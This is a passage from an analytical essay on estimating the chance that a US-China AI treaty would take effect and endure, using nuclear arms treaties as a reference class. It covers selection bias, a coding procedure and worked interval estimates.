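| Negotiations produce a signed treaty | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| The treaty takes effect | 75% | 82% | 90% |
| It lasts 20 years | 70% | 78% | 88% |
| It achieves most of its aim | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| All four | 11% | 19% | 39% |

With a ratio of 1.5, no single rate is off by more than ten points, but the final estimate is almost twice the true one. With a ratio of 3, the final estimate is nearly four times the true one.

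Leaving out a stage can distort the estimate as much. A forecaster who studies only treaties that took effect skips the first two rows. Even with accurate rates for the other two, the forecaster would get 70% × 40%, or 28%, when the true chance at the start of negotiations is 11%. Finke's list starts with treaties that had already taken effect.

Errors at different stages can also offset each other. Suppose the selection ratio is 3 for taking effect but 0.5 for achieving the aim, because writers remember treaties that parties broke. If the other two rates are correct, the estimate is 50% × 90% × 70% × 25%, or about 8%, slightly below the true 11%. A writer can therefore take nearly all cases from treaties that became binding and still be too pessimistic overall. The BWC could make a reader too pessimistic in this way if they know it mainly for the Soviet programme.

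The published rates for UN treaties and for organisations cannot replace the hypothetical ones, because they describe different groups.

### Whether prominent treaties are the right reference class

Someone who prefers the famous cases can object that the whole population of treaties is the wrong comparison. Most treaties are routine agreements on matters such as recognising diplomas, standardising road signs or sharing a river, and they succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would be front-page news from the day talks opened. It would most resemble other prominent agreements between rivals, so adding thousands of routine treaties would make the estimate more precise but less relevant.

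The data on organisations support part of this objection, since major organisations died less often than minor ones partly because of their size. A forecaster who knows that a planned AI inspectorate will have 300 staff has good reason to use the lower death rate. Correcting for the ratio of 2.3 to 3.0 would make that forecast worse, because it would discard useful information about the new agency.

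The objection justifies using agreements that were prominent when states signed them, but not the ones that are famous now. A forecaster can know that an AI accord will be prominent at signature, but not whether people will still talk about it in thirty years. That depends partly on whether the accord succeeds or fails, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict.

START II was prominent at the time and would belong in a reference class of major arms treaties, but someone listing the famous ones today would probably leave it out. The presidents of the United States and Russia agreed to pursue it in 1992 and signed it the next January, and it would have roughly halved START I's limit of 6,000 warheads. The same person would probably also miss the Seabed Treaty, which is still in force but gets little attention.

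Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 treaties were prominent at signature and 60 of them succeeded. Half of the successes are still famous, but only a fifth of the failures are. That leaves 30 famous successes and 8 famous failures, so the famous treaties have a success rate of 79%. The correct rate for a new treaty that is prominent at signature is 60%. The famous treaties overstate it by 19 percentage points because successes were more likely to stay famous. If failures were instead more likely to stay famous, as the League of Nations has, the famous treaties would understate the rate.

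A treaty's prominence is hard to judge in hindsight, because a researcher who knows that the Montreal Protocol worked may overrate how important it seemed in 1987. It is safer to use features recorded in documents from the time, such as which states signed, whether heads of government took part, what the treaty restricted and the size of its planned staff. A count of newspaper reports in the month of signature would also work. Dijkstra and Debre's membership test includes states that joined later, so researchers would have to count only the founding members.

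A narrow class also gives less precise estimates. The eight treaties between Washington and Moscow give a 75% chance of taking effect, almost the same as the UN's 77%, but the interval runs from 41% to 93%. The choice between the two classes matters much more for survival. None of the eight is in force, and the interval reaches only 32%, well below the 61% for organisations. Part of that difference comes from the treaties' design, since SALT I, START I, SORT and New START all had end dates, and a survival rate counts a treaty that ended on schedule as a failure.

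### A procedure for estimating the rate

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems with five steps:

1. Fix the outcome and the time limit before looking at any cases. "Took effect within five years of signature" is a usable outcome, and "succeeded" is not.
2. Choose the frame by features that were known at signature, such as the parties, the subject, the severity of the limits and the planned duration.
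3. Include stillborn agreements. If the forecast starts before signature, include negotiations that never produced a text as well.
4. Code every case in the frame, however dull. Two people should do this separately and record where they disagree.
5. Report a range that covers the strictest and most generous coding and at least one different frame.

A forecaster should first separate a treaty's legal status from what its parties do. The United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II for several years although it never took effect. When New START expired, Lewis and Stein described reports of an informal understanding between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. By October 2026, according to Kommersant, the two countries had neither formal arms control treaties nor unwritten understandings. A forecaster could reasonably measure either legal force or actual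 restraint, but should use the same measure in every case.

For the second and third steps, existing catalogues save time. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* covers informal arrangements as well as formal treaties. The State Department's collection of unperfected treaties includes the forgotten Washington treaty on submarines and gas. It is better to combine several lists, because an agreement missing from one may appear in another.

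### The procedure applied to an AI treaty

Suppose we want to know whether a signed treaty between the United States and China to limit AI would take effect and then run its full agreed term or, if it had no end date, remain in force. The eight nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are a small reference class of binding limits between two rival powers.

SALT I and START I clearly meet the test, since both took effect and ran to their end dates. SALT II and START II never took effect. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, and the United States withdrew from both. The other two are doubtful. New START reached its extended end date, but Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. SORT ended almost two years early because New START replaced it. The success rate is two in eight (25%) if neither doubtful case counts and four in eight (50%) if both do.

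Six or seven of Finke's eight agreements pass the same test, which gives a much higher range of 75% to 88%. The five still in force pass, and so does START I. The Washington Naval Treaty might pass, because Japan's notice took effect only when the treaty's minimum term was over.

Citation bias cannot explain most of that gap. The five agreements in Finke's list that remain in force are open to many states and have no end date, so they belong to a different class from a pact between two rivals. A fairer way to measure citation bias is to compare all eight nuclear treaties with the five of them that at least two AI governance texts name. One to three of those five meet the test (20% to 60%), compared with 25% to 50% of the full eight. Relying on the cited treaties therefore lowers the bottom of the range by five points and raises the top by ten. Switching from the nuclear treaties to Finke's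 list raises the estimate by 38 to 50 points.

Small changes to the frame matter less here. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which PBS lists among major nuclear agreements, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground and is still in force. Adding it raises the range to 33–56%. Adding START III instead lowers the original range to 22–44%. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on a framework for that treaty in 1997, but negotiations never began because they depended on START II taking effect, which it never did. Including START III also changes the question, because the estimate then starts before signature.

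Chance adds much more uncertainty than either change. The Wilson interval for two out of eight starts at 7%, and the one for four out of eight ends at 78%. A forecaster should therefore give 25% to 50% as the range from coding alone and say that eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. The forecaster should make any adjustment for how AI differs from missiles, or China from the Soviet Union, after that and report it separately, so readers can see how much of the final number comes from judgement rather than the treaties.
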